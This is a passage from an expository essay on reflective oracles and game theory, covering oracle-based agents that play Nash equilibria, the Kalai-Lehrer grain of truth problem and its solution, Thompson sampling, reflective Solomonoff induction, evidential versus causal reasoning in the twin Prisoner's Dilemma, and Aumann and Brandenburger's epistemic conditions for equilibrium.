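The same inequality applies to programs that may run forever. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and never halts with probability 0.3. Then $\text{eval}(M)$ lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The oracle answers 1 for every threshold below $\text{eval}(M)$ and 0 for every threshold above it, as if the program always halted and the remaining 0.3 were divided between the two outputs. This matters for learning agents that treat every program as a hypothesis about their environment, because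 they can't tell in advance which programs halt.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof to programs with more than two possible outputs. They make $\text{eval}(M)$ a probability distribution over the outputs, because values assigned to each output separately could add up to more than 1 for a program that never halts. The possible values of $\text{eval}(M)$ then form a simplex instead of an interval, and the rest of the proof is almost unchanged.

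Not every reflective oracle can be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program $K$ halts, we could ask the oracle about a program that runs $K$ and then returns 1. But if $K$ never halts, the oracle may answer as if that program had returned 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that no other method works with every reflective oracle either. The proof uses a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. If a program could use this oracle to solve the halting problem, it could calculate the exact probability with which the oracle answers a question about the program itself. It could then always return the less likely output, which would bring back the liar's contradiction. An ordinary liar can't do this because it only receives random answers and can't calculate their exact probabilities.

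### An agent that makes one call

To build an agent, Fallenstein and colleagues describe its environment with a program $W(a)$, which simulates what happens if the agent takes action $a$ (0 or 1) and returns the outcome. If the agent is unsure which laws govern its environment, $W$ first draws a hypothesis at random according to the agent's beliefs. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a rational value between 0 and 1.

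The agent can't in general work out its best action by running $W(0)$ and $W(1)$, because the environment may contain other agents that do the same, and the simulations would never end. Instead, define a program $E$ that runs $W(0)$ and $W(1)$ once each and then returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(W(1))-u(W(0))+1}{2}.$$

On average, $E$ returns 1 with probability above $1/2$ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent never runs $E$. It asks the oracle about it and does what the answer says:

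$$A = O(E,\tfrac12).$$

A reflective oracle answers 1 if action 1 is better and 0 if action 0 is better. If they are equally good, either answer is optimal. So if the oracle is reflective on $(E,1/2)$, the agent maximises expected utility. The converse also holds.

For example, suppose action 0 earns 20 dollars (utility 1) and action 1 earns 15 dollars (utility 0.75). Then $E$ returns 1 with probability 0.375. This is below $1/2$, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the 20 dollars.

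The agent obeys causal decision theory because $W(a)$ changes only the agent's own output. If a copy of the agent's program runs elsewhere in the environment, the copy's output stays the same. Every agent of this kind halts after one call, so there is no infinite regress and $E$ can run a world that contains such agents.

An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better of them with the third, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues explain that it can't estimate each action's expected utility and pick the highest, because estimates of finite precision can't show that two actions are tied. The agent needs the oracle for ties, which are also the only cases in which a player in equilibrium randomises.

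### Several agents play an equilibrium

Now let the environment contain $n$ agents of this kind, each with actions 0 and 1 and its own utility function. The program $W_i(a)$ takes $a$ as agent $i$'s action, runs the other agents' programs to get their actions, and returns the outcome. We build $E_i$ from $W_i$ as before and let $A_i = O(E_i,1/2)$. These programs refer to one another circularly, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows.

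Let $s_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ plays 1, which is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to $(E_i,1/2)$. Different calls are independent, so the agents randomise independently, as in an ordinary game. By the result for one agent, the oracle is reflective on $(E_i,1/2)$ if and only if every action that agent $i$ plays with positive probability is a best reply to the others' strategies. The strategies $s_1,\dots,s_n$ therefore form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all $n$ questions.

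To apply this to the uneven game, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and divide Row's payoffs by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1. If Column plays heads with probability $q$, Row expects $q$ from heads and $(1-q)/3$ from tails. If Row plays heads with probability $p$, Column expects $1-p$ from heads and $p$ from tails. Hence

$$\Pr(E_{\text{Row}}=1)=\frac{2q+1}{3},\qquad \Pr(E_{\text{Column}}=1)=1-p.$$

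Row's program returns 1 with probability exactly $1/2$ only if $q=1/4$, and Column's does so only if $p=1/2$. These values of $p$ and $q$ are the game's only equilibrium, so every reflective oracle gives them.

Both agents are then indifferent, and each plays heads with the right probability only because it follows the oracle's answer.

The environment can also contain a predictor that has no payoffs at all. In Death in Damascus, let the world program run the man's own program a second time to decide where Death waits. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability $x$, then after we scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, $E$ returns 1 with probability

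$$\frac12+\frac{9-20x}{22}.$$

A reflective oracle must make this equal to $1/2$, so $x=0.45$, the stable probability found earlier. The second run makes an independent call, so Death predicts the man's probability but not where he ends up.

Every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs also comes from some reflective oracle. If we fix the oracle's answers to the agents' $n$ questions at the equilibrium probabilities and repeat the existence proof with those coordinates held constant, we get an oracle that is reflective on all other questions. It is also reflective on the $n$ fixed questions, because the programs $E_i$ query the oracle only on those questions, and the fixed answers satisfy the reflectivity conditions there. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a set of independent vectors to a basis.

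### From equilibria back to oracles

The construction also works in reverse. Take $n$ questions $(M_1,p_1),\dots,(M_n,p_n)$ whose programs query the oracle only on these questions and each make at most $B$ calls. Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with $n(2B+1)$ players, each with actions 0 and 1, in which every Nash equilibrium gives answers that are reflective on these questions.

For each of the first $n$ players, the probability $x_i$ that player $i$ plays 1 represents the probability that the oracle answers 1 to $(M_i,p_i)$. Player $i$ gets $p_i$ for playing 0, whatever the others do. Its expected payoff for playing 1 should equal the probability that $M_i$ returns 1. In equilibrium, the player would then play 1 if that probability is above $p_i$ and 0 if it is below, which is the reflection condition.

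Such a payoff is difficult to write. For the program $D$, which returns 1 if two calls to $(D,1/2)$ both give 0, the payoff for playing 1 should average $(1-x)^2$. We can't use the main player's own action as the oracle's answer, because that answer would be 1 whenever the player considers playing 1. We also can't use one other player's action for both calls, because the two answers would always agree, so both would be 0 with probability $1-x$ instead of $(1-x)^2$.

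The solution is to add $B$ *copy players* for each main player. Each copy plays 1 with the same probability as its main player but randomises independently. For $D$, the main player's payoff for playing 1 is 1 if both copies play 0, and 0 otherwise. In general, the probability that $M_i$ returns 1 is a polynomial in $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with powers no higher than $B$, so $B$ copies of each main player are enough to build the payoff term by term.

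Each copy also needs an *auxiliary player* to keep its probability equal to the main player's:

- The copy gets 1 for choosing the same action as the auxiliary player.
- The auxiliary player gets 1 for choosing the same action as the main player when the copy has chosen the other one.

Let the main player play 1 with probability $m$ and the copy with probability $c$. The auxiliary player expects $c(1-m)$ from playing 0 and $(1-c)m$ from playing 1. The difference is

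$$c(1-m)-(1-c)m=c-m.$$

If $c$ were above $m$, the auxiliary player would choose 0 and the copy would match it, making $c=0$, which contradicts $c>m$. Assuming $c<m$ leads to a contradiction in the same way, so $c=m$ in every equilibrium, as with the copying gate in the PPAD-completeness proofs.

With $n=1$ and $B=2$, the game for $D$ has five players: one main player, two copies and two auxiliary players. In every equilibrium, the main player plays 1 with probability $1-1/\sqrt2$.

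For finite sets of questions like this, Nash's theorem implies that reflective answers exist. The proof needs no infinite-dimensional sets, and any algorithm that finds equilibria also finds the answers. A full reflective oracle must answer infinitely many questions, including ones about programs that can make unlimited calls.

### The shared oracle selects the equilibrium

In the uneven game all reflective oracles agree about the players, because there is only one equilibrium. Now suppose that two agents each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that they play 1. Then

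$$\Pr(E_1=1)=q,\qquad \Pr(E_2=1)=p.$$

The reflection conditions allow the oracle to answer 1 to both agents, answer 0 to both, or toss a separate fair coin for each. The agents' programs are the same in all three cases, so which one occurs depends on the choice of oracle, not on the agents' code or payoffs.

The oracle may also select an equilibrium that is bad for both agents. Suppose the agents still get 1 each if both play 1, but only 0.1 each if both play 0. Some reflective oracles answer 0 to both agents. Each agent then correctly predicts that the other will play 0, so its best response is to play 0.

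All this depends on the agents using the same oracle. Suppose the first agent's oracle answers 1 to both queries, and the second agent's answers 0 to both. Each oracle is reflective, so it is right about programs that use it. But the first agent will play 1 and the second will play 0, so they will fail to match every time.

Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for beliefs that depend on one another. They call the assumption that everyone uses the same oracle critical, and find it hard to justify for people. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. A culture can plausibly provide a convention such as which side of the road to drive on, but a reflective oracle settles every possible game in advance, including games that nobody has played.

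### The claim to found game theory

Fallenstein and Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) presented the result as a possible foundation for game theory "in which players aren't special". Classical game theory starts from a list of players, although people and computers are physical objects like rocks and clouds. An agent with a reflective oracle needs no such list, because it treats any other agents as part of its environment and uses a model of that environment to work out which action has the better consequences.

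The result removes the list of players, but I don't think it explains why agents would play an equilibrium. By the equivalence above, an oracle is reflective on the agents' questions exactly when its answers to them form an equilibrium, so anyone who assumes that causal maximisers share a reflective oracle has already assumed that they play an equilibrium. The result adds a different way to state this assumption. The definition of a reflective oracle requires only correct answers about programs and doesn't mention players, payoffs or best replies. Equilibrium follows for agents that use those answers to maximise utility, but the result doesn't explain how agents might come to share correct answers.

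The oracle also leaves out an uncertainty that real players have. Two people who need to choose the same action may not know which convention the other follows. Agents with a shared oracle can look up each other's probabilities to any precision, so they never have to guess which equilibrium the others are playing.

The outcome also depends on the assumption that oracle calls are independent. In the matching game, if the oracle tosses a separate fair coin for each agent, they fail to match half the time. If it tossed one coin and gave both agents the result, they would always match, although each would still play 1 with probability $1/2$. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, from a May 2015 workshop whose participants included Jessica Taylor, considers oracles with correlated answers and finds that causal agents then play a more general kind of equilibrium.

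Causal decision theory matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator 0. Write 1 for cooperating, and let $q$ be the probability that the other player cooperates. Then $E$ returns 1 with probability $0.4-0.1q$, which is always below $1/2$. Every reflective oracle therefore leads both agents to defect, even if they run identical programs and could be sure of making the same choice.

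*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions along with everything else and treat a possible action as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent can cooperate with its copy, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Reflective oracles therefore lead to Nash equilibrium for agents that reason causally, but not necessarily for agents that reason in other ways.

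It is harder to say what should replace Nash equilibrium for agents that reason from evidence. The Stanford workshop proposed a definition under which mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium. A reader pointed out that the definition accepts any outcome if, for each alternative action a player could take, some choice by the other player would leave that player no better off. By that test, both players choosing heads would be an equilibrium of the uneven game, although Column then loses for certain and would win by switching. The workshop report's author agreed that the definition was probably wrong.

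The agents have unlimited computing power, nearly all of it in the oracle, since each agent calls the oracle only once. No program can compute a reflective oracle, and even finding its answers for a finite set of agents is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of their game. The environment must also be a program that uses the same oracle, so the oracle is in effect part of the laws of physics. Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited computing power, and offer their agents as an idealisation. They argue that studying perfect reasoners that are part of their environment can help show which features of real systems come from limited computation and which come from being part of the world they reason about.

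## Learning agents and the grain of truth problem

Agents that share a reflective oracle can look up one another's probabilities, but people have to learn from experience. If an opponent at Rock-Paper-Scissors usually plays rock, a sensible player answers with paper, even though the equilibrium strategy is to play all three actions with equal probability. Wyeth and colleagues give this example and see no convincing reason for such a player to follow an equilibrium from the start. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that when all the players are learning, play approaches an equilibrium, provided that no player's initial beliefs rule out what the others actually do.

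### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The players play the same finite game every day, forever. They see all past actions, know their own payoffs and discount later payoffs by a factor $\gamma$ per day. A strategy now gives the probability of each next action after every possible history. A *Bayesian* player starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the strategies the others may be using. The player updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each day and plays a best reply to the current beliefs. The player need not know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

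A player's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the strategies that the other players actually use. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. "Close" means that actual play and the equilibrium give nearly the same probabilities to future histories, except on a set of histories with total probability at most $\varepsilon$.

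The proof first shows that the players learn to predict one another. Let $\mu(h)$ be the true probability of a history $h$, and $\xi(h)$ its probability according to one player's beliefs. If the prior gives weight $c$ to the true strategies, then $\xi(h) \ge c\,\mu(h)$. Taking logarithms and splitting the history into days gives

$$\sum_{t\le n}\ln\frac{\mu(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\xi(a_t\mid h_{<t})}=\ln\frac{\mu(h)}{\xi(h)}\le\ln\frac1c,$$

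where $a_t$ is what happens on day $t$ and $h_{<t}$ is the history before it. The sum measures how much better someone who knew the true strategies would have forecast. It stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, so the player's errors must die out. If the opponent has two actions and $c$ is $1/1000$, the forecast probability is off by more than 0.1 on at most about 345 days on average, over the whole infinite game. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that forecasts of the entire future become accurate too, not just those of the next day.

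Once the forecasts are nearly right, a best reply to them is nearly a best reply to what the others are doing. The players may remain wrong about how the others would respond to actions that nobody takes, so the theorem concerns play rather than strategies.

The equilibrium that play approaches is an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can have more equilibria than the one-day game. In the uneven version of Matching Pennies, for example, Row could always play heads while Column plays heads on two days out of five and tails on the others. Row would then average 1.2 and Column 0.6, more than the $3/4$ and $1/2$ they get in the one-day equilibrium. If both players are patient and would respond to any departure from this pattern by playing the one-day equilibrium from then on, neither gains by departing.

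### A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated the condition with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. We can keep the earlier payoffs: 0.6 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection, and 1 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. A player using strategy $g_t$ cooperates until $t$ days have passed or either player has defected, and then defects permanently. Under $g_\infty$ there is no time limit, so the player never defects first. Both players' priors give positive probability to all of these strategies and to no others.

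Whatever the exact weights, one of the strategies $g_t$ is a best reply. After the first defection, the other player will defect forever, so it is best to do the same. A player therefore only has to choose when to defect first, and each choice corresponds to one of the $g_t$. The other player's prior gives the chosen strategy positive probability, so both priors contain a grain of truth.

The outcome depends on the weights. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a player who gives $g_\infty$ a probability of at least $1/2$ never defects first. Defecting today earns at most 1 today and 0.2 a day afterwards, a discounted average of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. Cooperating until the other player defects is worth at least $\tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Every further day of cooperation makes $g_\infty$ more probable, so two such players cooperate forever. But if their priors make $g_5$ the best reply for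 one player and $g_8$ for the other, both cooperate for five days, the first defects on the sixth, and both defect from the seventh day on. Permanent cooperation backed by a threat of defection and permanent defection are both equilibria of the repeated game.

This class of strategies is very narrow, however. It leaves out *tit for tat*, which copies the other player's last action, and every other strategy that forgives a defection. If an opponent returned to cooperation, the player would be observing an event with prior probability zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe after that.

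### Why wider classes fail

Widening the class by adding missing strategies one at a time is circular, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. If Column's best reply is missing from Row's prior, we can add it, but this changes Row's beliefs and perhaps Row's best reply, which may now be missing from Column's prior. Adding that one may change Column's best reply again. The class therefore has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains best replies to beliefs about its own members. We can't include every strategy either, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many.

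Including all computable strategies in the prior does not solve the problem, as a diagonal argument shows. Suppose that Row's prior in the uneven game gives positive probability to every computable strategy, and that Row has a computable, deterministic best reply. Column can then compute what Row will do each day and play the opposite face. This strategy is computable, so Row's prior includes it, and Row learns to predict it. Row therefore becomes nearly certain of getting 0 every day, but could get at least 1 today by switching to the other face, so Row's strategy was not a best reply. Hence no deterministic best reply of Row's is computable, and a Column who considers only computable strategies gives every such reply probability zero.

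John Nachbar proved general results of this kind in 1997 and 2005. They apply to games like Matching Pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player limited to pure strategies would do better by choosing after the opponent than before. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise them, no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

- Players who use strategies from the class learn to predict each other.
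- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability.
- The class always contains at least a near-best reply to a player's beliefs.

The reason is much the same as in the computable case. The last two properties ensure that Row has a deterministic strategy that is nearly a best reply. The second property makes the reversal of that strategy available to Column, and the first ensures that Row predicts the reversal.

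In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in the payoffs. Suppose we add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff before play begins. In the uneven game, Row's prize of 3 might become $K = 3.00141\ldots$. An impatient Row who expects Column to play heads with probability $b$ is indifferent only if $K = (1-b)/b$. Row's prior, fixed before the draw, determines $b$ after each history. There are only countably many histories, so Row can be indifferent at only countably many values of $K$, and with probability 1 a random draw equals none of them. Row then never has a reason to randomise, and by the same argument neither does Column. If players who don't randomise learned to predict each other, the one who was losing would switch, so they can't both predict well and act on their predictions. With probability 1, they fail to learn to predict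 each other and don't converge to an equilibrium.

### A class that contains its own best replies

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published the first solution for a wide class of strategies in 2016, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. They suggested that reflective oracles could meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but didn't construct the class of strategies this requires or prove the claim. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, supply the construction and the proof. They also correct the earlier paper's claim that all players must know that the others are Bayesian.

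Fix a reflective oracle $O$, and let $\mathcal P$ be the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with calls to $O$. Every computable strategy belongs to $\mathcal P$. We can list $\mathcal P$ by listing all programs, because the oracle's answers define a strategy even for a program that never halts.

Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ be the strategies in this list, and choose positive weights $w_k$ that add up to 1. Someone who believes that an opponent uses $\pi_k$ with probability $w_k$ expects the opponent's actions to follow the mixture

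$$\zeta=\sum_k w_k\,\pi_k.$$

A program with the oracle can calculate the mixture's probabilities to any precision and therefore sample actions from it, so $\zeta$ itself belongs to $\mathcal P$. The mixture also *dominates* the class, meaning that for every $k$ it gives each sequence of actions at least $w_k$ times the probability that $\pi_k$ gives that sequence.

When a prior favours short programs, we can usually approximate its weights only from below, and the weights add up to less than 1. To forecast the next action, we then have to divide one such quantity by another, and we may not be able to approximate the quotient even from below. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that instead divides by its own probability, as completed by the oracle. The program finds this probability by querying the oracle about itself, so it never has to run itself.

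$\mathcal P$ also contains a best reply to the belief that every opponent plays $\zeta$. A program with the oracle can estimate the expected discounted payoff of each action to any precision, because payoffs on distant days count for little. It can then pick the better of two actions with one call to the oracle, just as agents that play only once do. If all players hold this belief and use such best replies, each actual strategy lies in $\mathcal P$ and $\zeta$ dominates it. Every prior therefore contains a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies.

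In the uneven game, very impatient players of this kind end up playing heads with probabilities close to $1/2$ and $1/4$, although neither sets out to randomise. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, but it need not belong to $\mathcal P$. The best replies in $\mathcal P$ leave ties to the oracle, which may break them at random. Column can still run a copy of Row's program and reverse its output, but when the oracle breaks a tie at random, it does so separately for Row and for the copy, so Column can't foresee Row's action.

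### Reconciling the theorems

The class $\mathcal P$ lacks the third property in Nachbar's theorem, which concerns deterministic versions of randomising strategies. To show this, Wyeth and colleagues define a strategy that, on day $t$, queries the oracle about what the $t$-th program in the list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program in the list therefore takes, on at least one day, an action that this strategy plays with probability zero. The strategy is itself in the list, and on its own day it behaves like the liar program, playing each action with probability $1/2$.

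Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because Wyeth and colleagues assume computable payoffs. There are only countably many computable numbers, so a draw from a continuous distribution produces one with probability zero. With computable payoffs, two actions can be exactly equal in value. The mixture $\zeta$ includes programs that don't always halt, and the way the oracle completes them can shift the players' beliefs enough to produce such a tie.

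The two theorems are therefore compatible, but learning succeeds here only for a set of payoffs that has probability zero under a random draw. This restriction seems harmless for software, whose payoffs have finite descriptions, but it is harder to justify for people, since there is no obvious reason why their preferences should correspond to computable numbers.

### Players who don't know the game

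Bayesian players can fail to learn when they don't know the game. Suppose Row believes a certain action would end all future payoffs. Row never tries it, so never finds out that it is harmless and has a high payoff. This can't happen in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, because the players know their own payoffs for every combination of actions.

For unknown games, both the 2016 paper and Wyeth and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true, rather than maximising the average payoff over all hypotheses. The player keeps to that hypothesis until later payoffs count for only a small fraction of the total, then draws again. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a fraction of 1%, this takes 44 days, and the fraction shrinks as the game goes on. A player who gives some probability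 to the harmful-looking action being valuable will therefore sometimes test it for long enough to find out.

The hypotheses are now complete environments that include any other players, so a player need not know at the start whether there are other players or how many. This requires an oracle that covers both the players' actions and the environment's responses.

| | Bayesian players | Thompson sampling |
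|---|---|---|
| **Game** | Known, repeated every day, all actions visible | Unknown, need not repeat, may hide information |
| **Prior** | Over the others' strategies | Over environments that contain the others |
| **Guarantee** | With probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium | The probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply tends to 1 |

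The guarantee for Thompson sampling allows lapses to recur forever, as long as they become rarer. It also compares the player's performance only with what is still achievable, so a player who has done irreversible damage while exploring can count as near-optimal afterwards. Some of that exploration is a mistake by the player's own beliefs, so the result does not show that rational Bayesian players reach equilibrium in unknown games.

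### What limit-computable means in practice

A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program can make a sequence of guesses that converges to it, even with no known bound on the error of each guess. For example, a program can guess that a second program never halts, run the second program step by step, and change the guess if it halts. While the second program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the guess will change.

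Wyeth and colleagues describe a search that finds a limit-computable reflective oracle. At stage $k$, it assigns each of the first $k$ questions a multiple of $2^{-k}$ as the probability that the oracle answers 1. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks whether the answers contradict what the programs have done so far. If they don't, it tries to extend the answers to one more question with finer probabilities. If no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that an exact reflective oracle exists, and rounding its probabilities gives consistent answers at every stage, so the search never runs out of possibilities. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so each choice eventually stops changing.

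At stage 10 there are already about $10^{30}$ possible assignments for programs with two outputs, and no one knows in advance at which stage a given answer becomes final. Wyeth and colleagues write that their solution can be "computationally approximated arbitrarily closely", which is correct but comes with no bound on the time needed for a given accuracy. Their learning agents act on the limit of the search, but a real program would have to act on its current guess, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover that case.

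### Learning only part of a pattern

A grain of truth requires a hypothesis that covers everything the opponent does, but prediction can succeed without one. *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of forecasting, mixes the predictions of all programs, each a complete description of how the data arise, and gives more weight to shorter ones. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane found in 2011 that the ordinary version can fail to learn the simple rule that every second bit repeats the one before, if someone chooses the other bits based on its forecasts. A variant whose probabilities always add up to 1 does learn the rule.

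Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor based on a reflective oracle learns all computable rules of this kind, including rules that specify only probabilities. An *incomplete model* here gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the next bit after each history. If it has no opinion, the bounds are 0 and 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the predictor's forecast on day $t$ to the permitted interval. If the true source of the data respects the bounds, then

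$$2\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t d_t^2\Bigr]\le (K+C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the number of bits needed to describe the bounds and $C$ is a constant. Apart from respecting the bounds, the source can be anything, even uncomputable.

In the proof, Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies its forecasts but moves any forecast outside the permitted interval to the nearest end. A program with the same oracle can produce these corrected forecasts, so the hypothesis belongs to the class that the predictor dominates. The hypothesis can therefore outscore the predictor by only a limited total amount. Since each correction improves the expected score, large corrections must become rare. This argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because the forecasts are only limit-computable and the corrected version may fall outside the class.

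Suppose, for example, that Column repeats the previous day's face on every even day, and chooses on odd days in a way that no hypothesis captures. A reflective predictor still becomes nearly certain of Column's choice on even days. If $K + C$ is 100 bits, it gives the wrong face a probability above 0.1 on at most about 3,470 even days on average. This result concerns forecasts, and does not imply that players who have learned only part of each other's behaviour will approach an equilibrium.

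Kusum also proves that the forecasts are unbiased on every sequence of outcomes, in the following sense. If each day has a weight that depends computably on its forecast, and the total weight grows without limit, then the weighted average difference between outcome and forecast tends to zero. This applies even to an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below $1/2$, for which no single forecast is right. Suppose infinitely many forecasts were below 0.49. We could give those days full weight and let the weight fall continuously to zero between 0.49 and $1/2$. The event happens on every day that has any weight, so the average difference would stay above $1/2$ instead of tending to zero. The same argument works for any other threshold below $1/2$, and for forecasts above any threshold greater than $1/2$. The forecasts must therefore converge to $1/2$, the fixed point we obtained by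 filling in the jump.

### Agents that predict themselves

The Bayesian players described so far have beliefs about others' strategies but know their own. *Self-AIXI*, an idealised agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicts its own actions. It chooses the action that looks best now, assuming it will keep behaving as its past actions suggest, instead of planning ahead. It models itself and the world separately. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two models in their *embedded Bayesian agents*, which have hypotheses about whole "universes". Each universe specifies the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its observations.

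The agent's own action can then be evidence about the rest of the world. A causal reasoner updates its beliefs on what it observes but not on the action it is considering, whereas an evidential reasoner updates on both. The difference is clearest in the *twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself.

With the payoffs used above, a causal reasoner defects, as Fallenstein and colleagues' agents do, because defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the twin does. Cooperating would be evidence that the twin cooperates too, but it would not cause the twin to cooperate.

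An evidential reasoner knows that the two choices will be the same, so it expects 0.6 if it cooperates and 0.2 if it defects. Pairs of evidential reasoners therefore cooperate, and get three times as much as pairs of causal reasoners, which defect. A causal theorist can reply that evidential reasoners get more because each is lucky to have a twin that cooperates, and that either would get even more by defecting alone. But neither can defect alone if they are exact copies that reason deterministically from the same information.

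The definition of a Nash equilibrium is consistent with causal reasoning. It tests each player's strategy by changing it while holding the others' strategies fixed, so it compares mutual cooperation with one player defecting alone. If the players are exact copies, one can't defect alone. The two views disagree about whether that impossible outcome should still count, and no fixed-point theorem can settle the disagreement.

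The copies don't need to be exact for the evidential argument to work. Suppose that the other player matches the agent's choice with probability $s$, and otherwise cooperates with probability $q$ independently of the agent. If the agent's choice is not evidence about which case holds, cooperating has the higher evidential value when

$$0.4\,s>(1-s)(0.2+0.2\,q).$$

This is true for every $q$ if $s$ is above $1/2$, and for no $q$ if $s$ is below $1/3$. A causal reasoner defects at any value of $s$.

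Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential view partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent the effects of interventions. The second reason makes the choice convenient but doesn't rebut the causal objection.

They define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the strategies are optimal given the agents' actual similarities. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium of the game played once. Embedded Bayesian agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria,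 and under further conditions they move towards embedded equilibria. Kalai and Lehrer's players reach Nash equilibria instead because they treat the others' strategies as independent of their own choices.

Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth by extending reflective oracles to hypotheses about whole universes. They also introduce an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, and prove that it exists. This predictor's hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself, so it can forecast a universe in which other agents rely on the same forecasts. Its prior favours universes with short descriptions, which tends to make agents treat others as similar to themselves. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, adding a copy takes only a few more, while adding an unrelated agent of the same complexity takes another 1,000. Each universe with a particular unrelated agent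 is therefore far less probable than the universe with the copy, but there are far more such universes.

Evidential reasoning also requires a forecast of what would happen after an action the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's beliefs give every possible history a positive probability, which makes the forecast well defined but not necessarily accurate. Suppose an agent always defects against its twin, and the true hypothesis gives probability zero to the agent cooperating. When the agent considers cooperating, it conditions on an event the true hypothesis rules out, so its forecast comes entirely from false hypotheses. If the other player's action does not depend on the agent's in those hypotheses, the agent will keep defecting, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth and its forecasts of actual play are correct.

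## What existence does not say about how agents play

Nash's theorem proves that every finite game has an equilibrium. It doesn't follow that rational players would play one, or that people do. A rational player chooses a best reply to their beliefs about the others, but in an equilibrium those beliefs must also be correct. The proof doesn't show how players would come to hold correct beliefs.

### What rational players need to know

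Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what knowledge among players is sufficient for Nash equilibrium. They call a player rational if the player maximises expected payoff given their beliefs, and say that a player knows something if the player gives it probability 1. A fact is *mutual knowledge* if every player knows it. It is *common knowledge* if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

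If each player knows the others' strategies and their own payoffs, rationality is enough, because each player then picks a best reply to what the others are doing. But players who choose at the same time rarely know each other's choices, so the main results concern their beliefs. With two players, the beliefs about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if the following are mutual knowledge:

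- both players' payoffs;
- the fact that both players are rational;
- what each player believes about the other's action.

A belief about the other player's action is a probability distribution over actions, so it has the same form as a mixed strategy. If Column thinks that Row may play heads, then heads must be a best reply to Row's belief, because Column knows Row's payoffs and beliefs and knows that Row is rational. The same is true of every action that either player thinks the other may play. Each belief therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other belief, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

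With three or more players, the beliefs must be common knowledge, and the players must have a *common prior*, which means that their beliefs differ only because they have different information. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge. Under these conditions, the other players agree on what each player is likely to do, and these shared beliefs form an equilibrium.

Without a common prior, the players' beliefs about the individual players may not form an equilibrium, even if everyone is rational and everyone's beliefs are common knowledge. In an example of Aumann and Brandenburger's, Rowena and Colin play ordinary Matching Pennies. Matt, whose choice doesn't affect them, can take a sure 2 or a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium the coins are fair and independent, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. But if Matt thinks that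 each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and that the two match with probability $3/4$, the bet is worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. In another version the players have a common prior, but their beliefs are only mutual knowledge, and Matt again takes the bet.

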